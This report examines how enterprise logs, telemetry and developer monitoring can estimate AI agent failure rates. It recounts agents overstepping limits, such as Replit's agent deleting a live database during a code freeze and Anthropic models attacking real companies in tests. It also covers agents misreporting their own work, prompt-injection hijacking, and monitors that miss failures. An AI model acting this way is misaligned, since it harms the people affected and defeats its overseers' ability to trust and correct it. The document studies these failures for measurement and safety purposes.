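# What enterprise deployment data could reveal about real-world AI agent failures

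## What counts as an agent failure, and what a failure rate requires

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval along the way. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, read mail and move money. When a chatbot makes a mistake, someone usually reads it before acting on it. An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone sees it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review.

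The developer is the company that makes the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent in its own work, such as a bank or a two-person software firm. Other vendors sell finished agents to deployers.

Enterprise use of agents produces activity logs, security incident reports, survey answers and insurance claims. In principle, these records could show how often agents fail in ordinary work. Whether they do depends on what counts as a failure and what the number of failures is divided by.

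### One session and its trace

Suppose an online shoe shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The agent looks up the order, finds two charges of £60, instructs the payment system to refund one, receives a confirmation and tells her the money is on its way.

The trace records that session in sequence. It includes the customer's message, each tool call with its exact inputs, each result, the agent's reply and, in many systems, the reasoning text the model produced between steps. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for programmers, defines a trace as the "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". Traces and usage counts that software collects automatically while agents run are called telemetry.

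Real traces are much longer than the shoe shop's. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents at work on GitHub, where programmers host software projects, covers 635,886 sessions averaging about 119 log entries each. The total, 75.6 million entries, is far more than any company could have people read.

Even a complete trace can omit the failure. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shoe shop, the payment system might confirm the refund and then never pay it. The trace would show only the confirmation, so finding the failure would require a record from outside the trace, such as the customer's bank statement.

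### Misbehaviour, overreach and hijacking

Misbehaviour means that an agent breaks an instruction or a rule, or gives a false account of its work, with no attacker involved. If the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above £50, the session above was misbehaviour, even though it looked like good service. The trace may not show this if the rule is in a staff handbook that the agent never received, and people could then reasonably disagree about whose failure it was.

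Overreach is misbehaviour in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For example, the agent refunds the £60 and also closes the customer's account.

Hijacking means an attacker redirects the agent, usually through instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The customer's email might contain an instruction, in invisible text, to send the shop's customer list to an outside address, and the agent might comply.

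The first two kinds are common in real coding work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, acted beyond the stated scope in 10%, and misreported the state of its own work in 23%. (One episode can carry several labels.) It had misread what the programmer wanted in 27%, often because the request was vague, and written faulty code in 18%. A bug is a mistake, but it doesn't break an instruction in the ordinary sense. Either definition of failure is valid, but a study that counts bugs will report far more failures than one that counts only misbehaviour.

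Consequences need their own labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records realised harm only where a real party suffered a consequence. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists the case as a demonstrated weakness instead. A near miss is a failure in real use that somebody caught or that happened to cause no harm, as when the payment provider blocks the shoe shop's unauthorised refund.

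Official definitions blur this last distinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "incident" only for events that lead to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts these definitions. A near miss and a researcher's demonstration can both qualify as hazards, but a failure rate should include only the near miss, because it arose in ordinary use. The demonstration arose because a researcher went looking for the problem, so it provides little evidence of how often people encounter it at work.

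### From a count to a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Aviation's standard unit of exposure is the flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites as a model of how mature fields state reliability. AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure.

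The choice of unit changes the look of the result a great deal. Take an invented company whose agent fails ten times in a year, over 5,000 sessions of 60 tool calls each. (Sixty is realistic for coding: Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session.)

| Unit of exposure | Exposure in the year | The same ten failures |
|---|---|---|
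| Session | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Tool call | 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Company-year | 1 | 10 per year |

A manager deciding whether to hand over a task probably wants the first figure, and an insurer pricing a yearly policy wants the last. One figure can also change while another stays the same. Suppose that next year the company gives its agent longer jobs, with 300 tool calls per session, while the number of sessions and the failure rate per call don't change. The company would then have 50 failures, or one in every 100 sessions. The failure rate per session would be five times higher, even though the rate per action was the same.

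Researchers do have exposure figures for coding on public projects. *AgentLogs* includes sessions whatever their outcome, so a failure rate can count the successful ones in its denominator. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from programmers who opted in, contained more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls by September 2026. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 visible breakdowns from 20,574 sessions, or about 78 per 100 sessions, though some sessions contained several and others none.

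That figure sounds alarming until one asks how bad the breakdowns were. About nine in ten cost the programmer effort or trust and did no irreversible damage, by the same authors' estimate, although severity was the label on which their automated classifier did worst. Rabanser and colleagues build severity into the measurement itself. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations),

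where a minor violation weighs 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 2% of tasks scores 0.995. So does an agent that commits grave ones in 0.5% of tasks. Few companies would think those two agents equally safe, and Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average because averaging can bury rare disasters.

### How a failure becomes evidence

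Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the failures, which outsiders can almost never make. They learn of a failure only if someone notices it, a record of it survives, someone attributes it to the agent, and someone tells people outside the organization.

Agent failures can be hard to detect. Tang and colleagues could study only the failures that programmers complained about in the chat, so they would have missed any case where a programmer rejected the agent's work or fixed the code by hand without commenting. False progress reports make detection harder, because users who are told that all tests passed have less reason to check the work.

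Telemetry runs continuously, so it can record a failure before anyone notices it. The trace helps only if it still exists when someone looks for it. For example, a company that deletes its traces after 30 days will have no trace to check if a customer complains 60 days after the failure.

Attribution means establishing that the agent, rather than an employee or an ordinary software bug, caused the problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued for activity logs partly because they let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. Even with logs, investigators may find several causes. When a malicious web page hijacks an agent, Ezell and colleagues would list both the page and the missing filter on the agent's inputs as causes. Bengio and colleagues warn that when several agents work together, it may be hard to identify even when and how the failure occurred.

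The next stage is disclosure to a customer, a regulator, an insurer or the press, and much detail is lost here. Ezell and colleagues observe that reporting to public incident databases is voluntary, so the entries usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning text, which an investigator would often need to find the cause.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Company A's agent fails 1,000 times in a year. Staff notice 400 of the failures and attribute 200 of those to the agent. The company discloses 20 and claims on its insurance for 5. Assume for simplicity that every trace survives. Then

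public count = 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20.

Outsiders cannot work backwards from 20 to 1,000 because they do not know the three shares, which differ between companies. Company B runs the same number of sessions with a much better agent, watches it closely and is open about what goes wrong.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 50 |
| Noticed | 400 | 40 |
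| Attributed to the agent | 200 | 32 |
| Disclosed | 20 | 20 |
| Claimed on insurance | 5 | 5 |
| True failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

The two companies would look identical to a newspaper or an insurer, even though one has a failure rate twenty times the other's. Trends mislead in the same way. If Company A improved its monitoring and noticed 800 failures instead of 400, its public count would double to 40 even though its agent had not changed.

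The shares also depend on the kind of failure, which the invented example leaves out. People notice a missing database within hours but may never notice a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet. So the failures that become public are probably more dramatic than the typical one, and multiplying them by a single factor would misrepresent the rest.

### The Replit database deletion, step by step

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. Around 18 July, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges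 we hit vibe coding*.

SaaStr was the deployer and Replit the vendor of the agent. (The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Replit as "both Developer and Deployer", so a tally by deployer based on that page would count this failure under Replit.) No attacker was involved. The agent broke an instruction and ran destructive commands that nobody had authorised, so the deletion counts as overreach. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. This error is harder to classify. SaaStr calls it deception, but the same account notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would fit a mistake.

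Lemkin noticed the deleted database himself, but other failures that week were easier to miss. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his complaints about fake data, fake reports and false statements about a software test.

Outsiders know the incident from the chat, which Lemkin posted on X as screenshots. Replit's systems presumably held a fuller record that included the database commands. The agent's confession is weaker evidence of what caused the deletion than it seems, because it answered a leading question and the agent also gave Lemkin false information about the rollback. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed, adding that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The better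 evidence is the statement of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data. A second cause was that Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and live operation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so the agent's experiments could affect the real records.

The case became public because Lemkin was already posting about his experiment day by day, not because a rule required anyone to report it. Replit's social media accounts had not yet addressed his posts when The Register published its story. Masad then promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported, and Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, covered the story for *Fortune*'s business readers on 23 July. A deployer with no following would more likely have written to customer support, and the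 failure would not have become public.

An insurer's claims file would probably not have recorded the deletion. SaaStr's account mentions no claim. The rollback worked by 19 July, and Replit had offered a refund to the user, whose posts put his extra charges at several hundred dollars. The remaining loss was time, but its extent is unclear because heise online reports a loss of around 100 working hours, while SaaStr says the user spent more than 100 hours building before the deletion. Policyholders normally bear the first part of any loss themselves, and this loss probably would not have exceeded that amount.

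Kumar and colleagues treat the case as real data loss, and a real company did briefly lose its live data. If Lemkin had believed what the agent told him about the rollback, the same failure might have caused a permanent loss and perhaps a claim.

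## Activity logs kept by organisations that run agents

A deployer holds the traces of its own agents, so it can look for failures without waiting for a user like Lemkin to complain in public. To estimate a failure rate, the company samples the traces, lists failure types, has an AI model search the sample for each type, has people check some of the model's answers, and calculates a percentage. A different choice at any step would change that percentage.

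Meta has taken these steps for a coding agent that thousands of its developers use. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) found at least one misbehaviour in 29.2% of sessions.

### How Meta arrived at 29.2%

Having an AI model read every trace costs too much at production volume, according to *Taxi* (2026), a paper on software for analysing traces. Companies therefore read only a sample. The Meta team ran its classifiers on 10% of each day's traffic, about 8,000 traces, and also drew a fixed set of about 42,900 at random from five consecutive weeks. (The text gives 42,920 traces, but the percentages are based on 42,807.) A sample of that size is large enough for studying common failures, but a rare failure that occurs in one session in 100,000 would probably not appear in it.

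The list of failure types came from unhappy users. Meta's tool has "Like" and "Dislike" buttons, and the team read hundreds of disliked sessions to see what had gone wrong. They settled on four types:

- The agent does not follow the user's instructions.
- It makes changes that nobody requested.
- It repeats itself in a loop, for example by making the same tool call three or more times in a row.
- It keeps calling tools wrongly and does not correct itself.

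A list made this way will probably miss failures that users never notice. The list also has no separate entry for false reports of finished work, which were common in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, and none for hijacking.

For each type, an AI model then read the trace and answered yes or no. The team gave it examples from real complaints, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, did best of the models they tried. The team planned to act on the results, so they wanted few false alarms and required at least 80% precision, meaning that at least four in five flagged sessions had to be real cases.

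| Failure type | Sessions flagged | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Tool failures | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| Loops | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| At least one of the four | 12,499 | 29.2% |

The four shares add up to more than 29.2% because one session can have several problems.

Most of these failures are nuisances. A looping agent wastes time and computing power until someone stops it, and "instructions not followed" includes agents that only explained too much. Loops and faulty tool calls don't by themselves break an instruction, so a stricter count of misbehaviour would keep only the first two rows of the table. That count would cover between 16% and 23% of sessions, depending on how far the two rows overlap. The unrequested changes are the closest match to overreach, but the classifier did not grade them by severity,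 so a stray edit to an unrelated file counts the same as a destructive one.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The 29.2% is a share of flagged sessions. Some flags are false alarms, and the classifier also misses some real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags. With both precision and recall, anyone can correct the rate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall.

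Multiplying the number of flagged sessions by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the missed cases. If the classifier flags 292 of 1,000 sessions at 80% precision, about 234 of those are real failures. If recall is 70%, those 234 are 70% of all failures, so the total is about 334 and the true rate is 33%. If recall is 90%, the total is about 260 and the true rate is 26%.

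These figures illustrate the method and do not estimate Meta's true rate. The team required at least 80% precision for each failure type separately, so precision for the combined figure could be lower. The four classifiers raised 17,893 flags. If a fifth were false and each false flag was the only one on its session, only 71% of the 12,499 flagged sessions would be real cases. Recall is even less certain, because Nanda and colleagues give no figure for it.

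Automatic checks can miss most of the failures in an agent's logs. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored each conversation, and an automatic check decided whether it passed. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human review found. The check passed every conversation in a batch of 100, in which human review confirmed 23 defects.

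The judge had often noticed that something was wrong. Across a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the automatic check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, so nothing the judge wrote could make a conversation fail. The correction formula is no help here, because a flagged rate of zero stays at zero whatever the recall. A company that reports no failures may have an excellent agent, or it may have a check that cannot register them. (The conversations were computer-generated and deliberately heavy on difficult cases, so recall with real customers would probably be higher.)

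False reports of success are especially hard for AI judges to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents in simulated tasks, where the true outcome was known. It reports that in one set of tasks, agents used confident language whether or not their actions had worked, and the judges took that confidence as evidence of completion.

Researchers can measure recall as well as precision. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built a classifier to find accounts of agent failures in Reddit posts and reported a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66. They chose a strict threshold to keep precision high, which usually lowers recall. The true recall may be lower than 0.66, because most of the posts they checked by hand were ones the classifier had already flagged. Meta's team also prioritised precision, so its classifiers may miss a fair number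 of failures too.

Measuring recall requires people to read unflagged sessions as well as flagged ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how to do this with a hand-labelled calibration sample. They use a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It replaces precision with specificity, the share of sound sessions that the classifier correctly leaves alone:

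true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

The two formulas give the same result on the sample where people measured the errors. The second works better on other samples, because precision depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound sessions. If 30% of sessions contain a failure, its precision is 87%. If only 3% do, its precision falls to 33%, because sound sessions are so much more numerous that they account for most of the flags. This is one reason rare, serious failures are harder to count than common annoyances.

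Lee and colleagues also show that running the classifier on more traces does not remove the uncertainty from a small hand-labelled sample. The human labels can be wrong too. When two people independently reviewed the same 80 conversations from the ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Zhang and colleagues concluded that in seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a defect.

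### Comparisons inside one company

Not knowing a classifier's recall matters less when the same classifier measures both sides of a comparison. Nanda and colleagues compared sessions that used two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Failure type | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.55% | 5.2% |
| Tool failures | 10.99% | 11.08% |
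| Loops | 2.18% | 3.59% |

Opus followed instructions better and made fewer unrequested changes, but it looped more often. The small difference in tool failures could easily be due to chance. A single overall failure rate would have hidden these opposing changes. The differences could still have other explanations. If developers chose Opus for harder jobs, for example, that could account for some of the extra loops. A new model's descriptions of its work might also be more persuasive, which would make the classifier miss a larger share of failures and the agent look better than it is.

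The strongest evidence from Meta comes from a 15-day experiment with Wink, a system that tries to correct the agent while it works. Every few steps, a second AI model checks the trace and, if it detects a problem, inserts advice that the agent reads but the user does not see. The team switched Wink on for half of the live traffic and left it off for the other half.

With Wink on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative drop of 4.2%. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and the agent processed 5.3% fewer tokens. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant. These are Meta's standard usage measures, so they do not depend on the misbehaviour classifier being right.

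In the same paper, an AI judge found that agents recovered in 91% of the sessions where Wink stepped in once. This figure is easy to misread as Wink's effect, but it has no comparison group, and the team noticed that some agents had recovered before delayed advice reached them. The experiment gives a better idea of Wink's effect, although its averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong.

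Failure rates also depend on whether sessions or individual calls are counted. Tool failures affected 14% of sessions in the five-week sample but only about 5% of calls in the experiment. The definitions differ too, because a session counted as a tool failure only if the agent failed repeatedly or ignored an error.

### Counting complaints in public coding sessions

Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's analysis because the traces are private. Tang and colleagues used public traces instead. Of their 20,574 sessions, 14,789 came from programmers who used a tool called SpecStory to export their chat histories to GitHub, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*.

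GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, first extracted 29,896 candidate episodes of developer pushback. In a second pass, it discarded those where the developer had not objected or the log did not contain enough evidence, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and scored the coverage at 1.77 out of 2, which suggests that the method found most of the visible complaints. This score does not measure recall, though, so it cannot go into the correction formula.

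In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, but 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted to enable passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the cloud settings in ways that wiped out existing user accounts. The rate would be about one such case per 1,900 sessions, but it is uncertain because the automated severity labels matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

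Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell. Constraint violations (38% of all episodes) and inaccurate self-reports (23%) made up a growing share of breakdowns, while the shares of overreach (10%) and faulty code shrank. Because breakdowns became less frequent overall, constraint violations did not necessarily become more frequent. Breakdowns may have fallen because agents improved, or because developers started giving them longer jobs and checking the results less closely, and complaints alone are not enough to tell which.

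Some kinds of failure are more likely to draw a complaint than others. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to object when an agent breaks a rule or exceeds its task, but may repair a small bug themselves. The worst failures may also be among the least visible. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated as most severe the same types of failure they considered hardest to notice.

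Both collections contain only sessions that users chose to make public, and those users are mostly early adopters. Private projects and internal company work are largely missing, and a bank's payment agent would not appear at all.

Even for similar sessions, the definition of failure can change the measured failure rate several times over. In *SWE-chat*, about 46% of user prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a correction, rejection or failure report. Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 breakdowns per user message, about a ninth of that rate, in command-line sessions, many of which came from an earlier release of the same collection. Neither figure is wrong, but Tang and colleagues required quotations to support each breakdown and could count several complaints as one.

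### Failures that leave no error in the log

The studies so far depend on someone objecting or on a trace that contains signs of trouble, but some failures produce neither. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one agent system for eight weeks and documented 22 failures that had gone unnoticed while every automatic check passed. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its only operator through messaging apps.

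The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. Typically, the owner noticed that a digest looked thin or that a promised analysis had not arrived.

One case shows how an error can disappear from view:

1. A malformed character in some collected text corrupted a request to an AI model, and the request failed.
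2. A logging mistake saved the error messages in the place where the next step expected to find news.
3. A model that was supposed to look for patterns in the news read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.)
4. The system sent this invented story to the owner as a routine digest.

A classifier reading only the last step would see a well-written report. In another case, a new daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it, so it produced no trace to sample. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked both the backups and the diagnostic tools, so the tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

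Wu's numbers describe one unusual system and should not be used as a general rate. The study included only failures that had escaped the automatic checks, which partly explains the checks' poor record. The owner was also unusually attentive. The study could not include undiscovered failures, so those that went unnoticed longest may be missing.

Wu later tried to automate the owner's reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes the resulting monitor, which looks for signs of invented or corrupted content in the assistant's output. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in that output for such a monitor to read. The monitor passed all six tests based on known failures but caught none of four new patterns. It raised no alerts in 12 days of live use. Wu did not count this as a success, because precision cannot be calculated without alerts.

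Better record-keeping would help with some of this, but common logging formats omit much of what an investigator needs. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) created 216 artificial traces in which an agent system picked up the wrong reference early and updated the wrong record several steps later. They asked five AI models to find the step where the problem began. With the full trace, the models succeeded in 34% to 97% of cases. With only the basic fields that two common telemetry standards cover, they still detected almost every failure but located its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Detection was easy because each artificial failure ended in an explicit error, unlike Wu's silent failures.

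### Why two companies' rates are not comparable

If a company keeps its sampling method, failure list and classifier fixed, it can learn whether a new model or safeguard reduces those failures. If it also measures the classifier's recall, it can estimate how common those failures are in its own work. Comparing its rate with another company's is much harder, as the published figures show.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Result |
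|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Any of four types that an AI classifier flags | 29.2% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | A breakdown that a developer objected to | 78 episodes per 100 sessions |
| *SWE-chat* | A prompt that corrects, rejects or reports a failure | About 46% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | A crash, missing reply or failed fixed test | 0 of 100 conversations |

Readers can't rank the four agents from this table, because the ordering agent has the best score but its check missed all 23 confirmed defects.

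Shared telemetry standards specify how to record an agent's steps, but not which outcomes count as failures or what unit to use when calculating a failure rate. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that a single model call is too small a unit to be informative, while a full trace takes a lot of resources to examine. It adds that the web's standard code for a successful request is not evidence that an agent did the right thing. A company that counts error codes will therefore record different failures from one that reads conversations.

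Agents also do different work at different organisations. Meta's agent explains, writes and reviews code inside a large private codebase, and can use more than a thousand specialised tools. A small firm whose agent only answers questions about code would probably see fewer tool failures, even with the same model.

For a fair comparison, both companies would need to use the same failure list and the same unit, test their classifiers on traces labelled by the same people, and account for differences in the tasks. Model developers who monitor their own agents can apply one classifier across many customers, which removes part of the problem. Deployers would have to show their traces to a common reviewer, but those traces often contain customer data and company secrets.

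## Model developers' monitoring of their own agents

Meta's engineers studied one agent inside one company. Model developers usually have a wider view, because many deployers send their agents' requests to the developer's servers, and each request carries much of the session so far. Developers also use agents heavily in their own work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents did significant engineering work inside AI companies. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks.)

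Model developers generate large numbers of agent traces from internal use alone. Meta's coding agent produced roughly 80,000 traces a day, or 12 million in five months. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of traces from its staff's coding agents, also over five months. Few deployers could match that volume. Most of what developers have published about failures comes from this internal use or from their own tests.

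### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI published its monitoring results in March 2026. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert in five months. None set off the highest alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden aim.

OpenAI's staff caused many of the 1,000 alerts by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI found that in real work, agents could overreach by being too eager to get around a restriction to finish the user's task.

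"Tens of millions" means at least 10 million, so moderate alerts came to at most 1 in 10,000 traces, if one conversation is one trace. Meta's 29.2% is almost 3,000 times that maximum, probably in large part because its classifiers also counted minor nuisances.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it's a fairly easy test of recall, because employees can report only what they notice.

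Alert counts cover only the traffic that a developer monitors, and unmonitored traffic may be different. In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The two figures describe different months and perhaps different traffic, so both could be right.

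### What zero cases can show

The number of traces and the monitor's recall determine how much a finding of "no cases at the highest level" rules out. The finding alone doesn't show that such cases never happen.

Suppose each trace has the same small chance *p* of containing some serious behaviour, and a perfect monitor reads *n* traces. The chance that it finds nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the true rate, the less likely an empty result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

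p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Real monitors miss things. If the monitor catches only a share *r* of real cases, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (r × n). A monitor that catches half of them therefore gives 6 ÷ n. With an invented total of 30 million traces and no alerts, the bounds look like this:

| Share of real cases the monitor catches | Highest rate consistent with no alerts |
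|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

Even the bottom row's rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 300 serious cases among the 30 million traces, with no alert for any of them.

For the most serious behaviour, nobody really knows which row applies. A developer needs known cases to measure the monitor's recall. If it has found none, it can plant artificial ones and see how many the monitor catches, but a model that was actually hiding its aims might behave differently from the planted examples.

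The rule of three also assumes that every session offers the same opportunity for failure. An agent that fixes a typo has little chance to do anything terrible. If only 3,000 of the 30 million sessions gave the agent a real opportunity, the bound for those sessions would be 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, even with a perfect monitor. The count also mostly has to start again when the developer releases a new model, because the new model may behave differently.

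### False alarms

A monitor's precision falls as failures become rarer, and it can be very low even if the monitor seldom flags harmless traces. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 traces, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless traces. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case, so roughly 1% of its alerts will be correct.

A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 30 million traces over five months would raise 30,000 false alarms, or about 200 a day, compared with two real cases a day. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real case will probably start to skim.

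OpenAI's monitor must have a lower false-positive rate than this at the moderate level. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or six or seven a day, so even if every one had been false, it would have wrongly flagged at most 0.01% of traces. The monitor may be very accurate. OpenAI may also have set a high threshold for a moderate alert, in which case some real failures fell below it.

A second check on the flagged traces reduces the number of false alarms. If it clears 99% of them, the 100 false alarms per real case fall to one. But each stage also misses some real cases, so two independent stages that each catch 80% of real cases catch only 64% between them.

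### Anthropic's searches of its transcripts

Anthropic ran the largest search that any developer has described in this area in two stages, after a smaller search of its own cybersecurity tests. The smaller search began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and checked whether the same had happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. A fourth incident came to light in August.

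All four arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
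- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

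These were actual harms, and without the search they might never have become public. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the omitted transcripts while gathering files for METR. Correcting for the classifier's precision and recall would not have helped, because the classifier never received these transcripts.

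Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which came mainly from safety tests, training environments and internal logs rather than customer conversations. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is a good sign, but four cases make a small test. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the wider search. The first scan looked for internet access, so it would have missed a model that faked its results inside a properly sealed environment.

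Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million. That rate is not very informative, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered no obvious opportunity for this failure. Three incidents in 141,006 test runs is a rate of 1 in 47,000, but with so few cases the 95% range is wide, from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

A more useful figure would be the rate among runs where the model had both a live connection and a task it couldn't finish by legitimate means. That rate could be much higher. In a later laboratory re-creation where the task had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

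None of these rates transfers to a bank or a software firm, because the models' task was to attack something and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models, in cybersecurity and other fields. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various misconfigurations but that none of these cases compromised outside systems, which makes them near misses.

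### How Anthropic changed its mind about the cause

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models' output had repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, which was a reasonable inference. By September, it had concluded that two faults in the models contributed: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

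Anthropic did further work on the same transcripts, including restarting the models from points partway through and altering the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the real setting clearer, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In the original transcript, the internal research model stopped on its own once it realised that the target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it continued the attack. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have credited the model with good judgement, when it may have stopped by chance. Developers are better placed than deployers to check for this. A deployer could try similar reruns with a released model, but not with an unreleased one. Anthropic also examined the model's internal computations, which deployers usually can't do.

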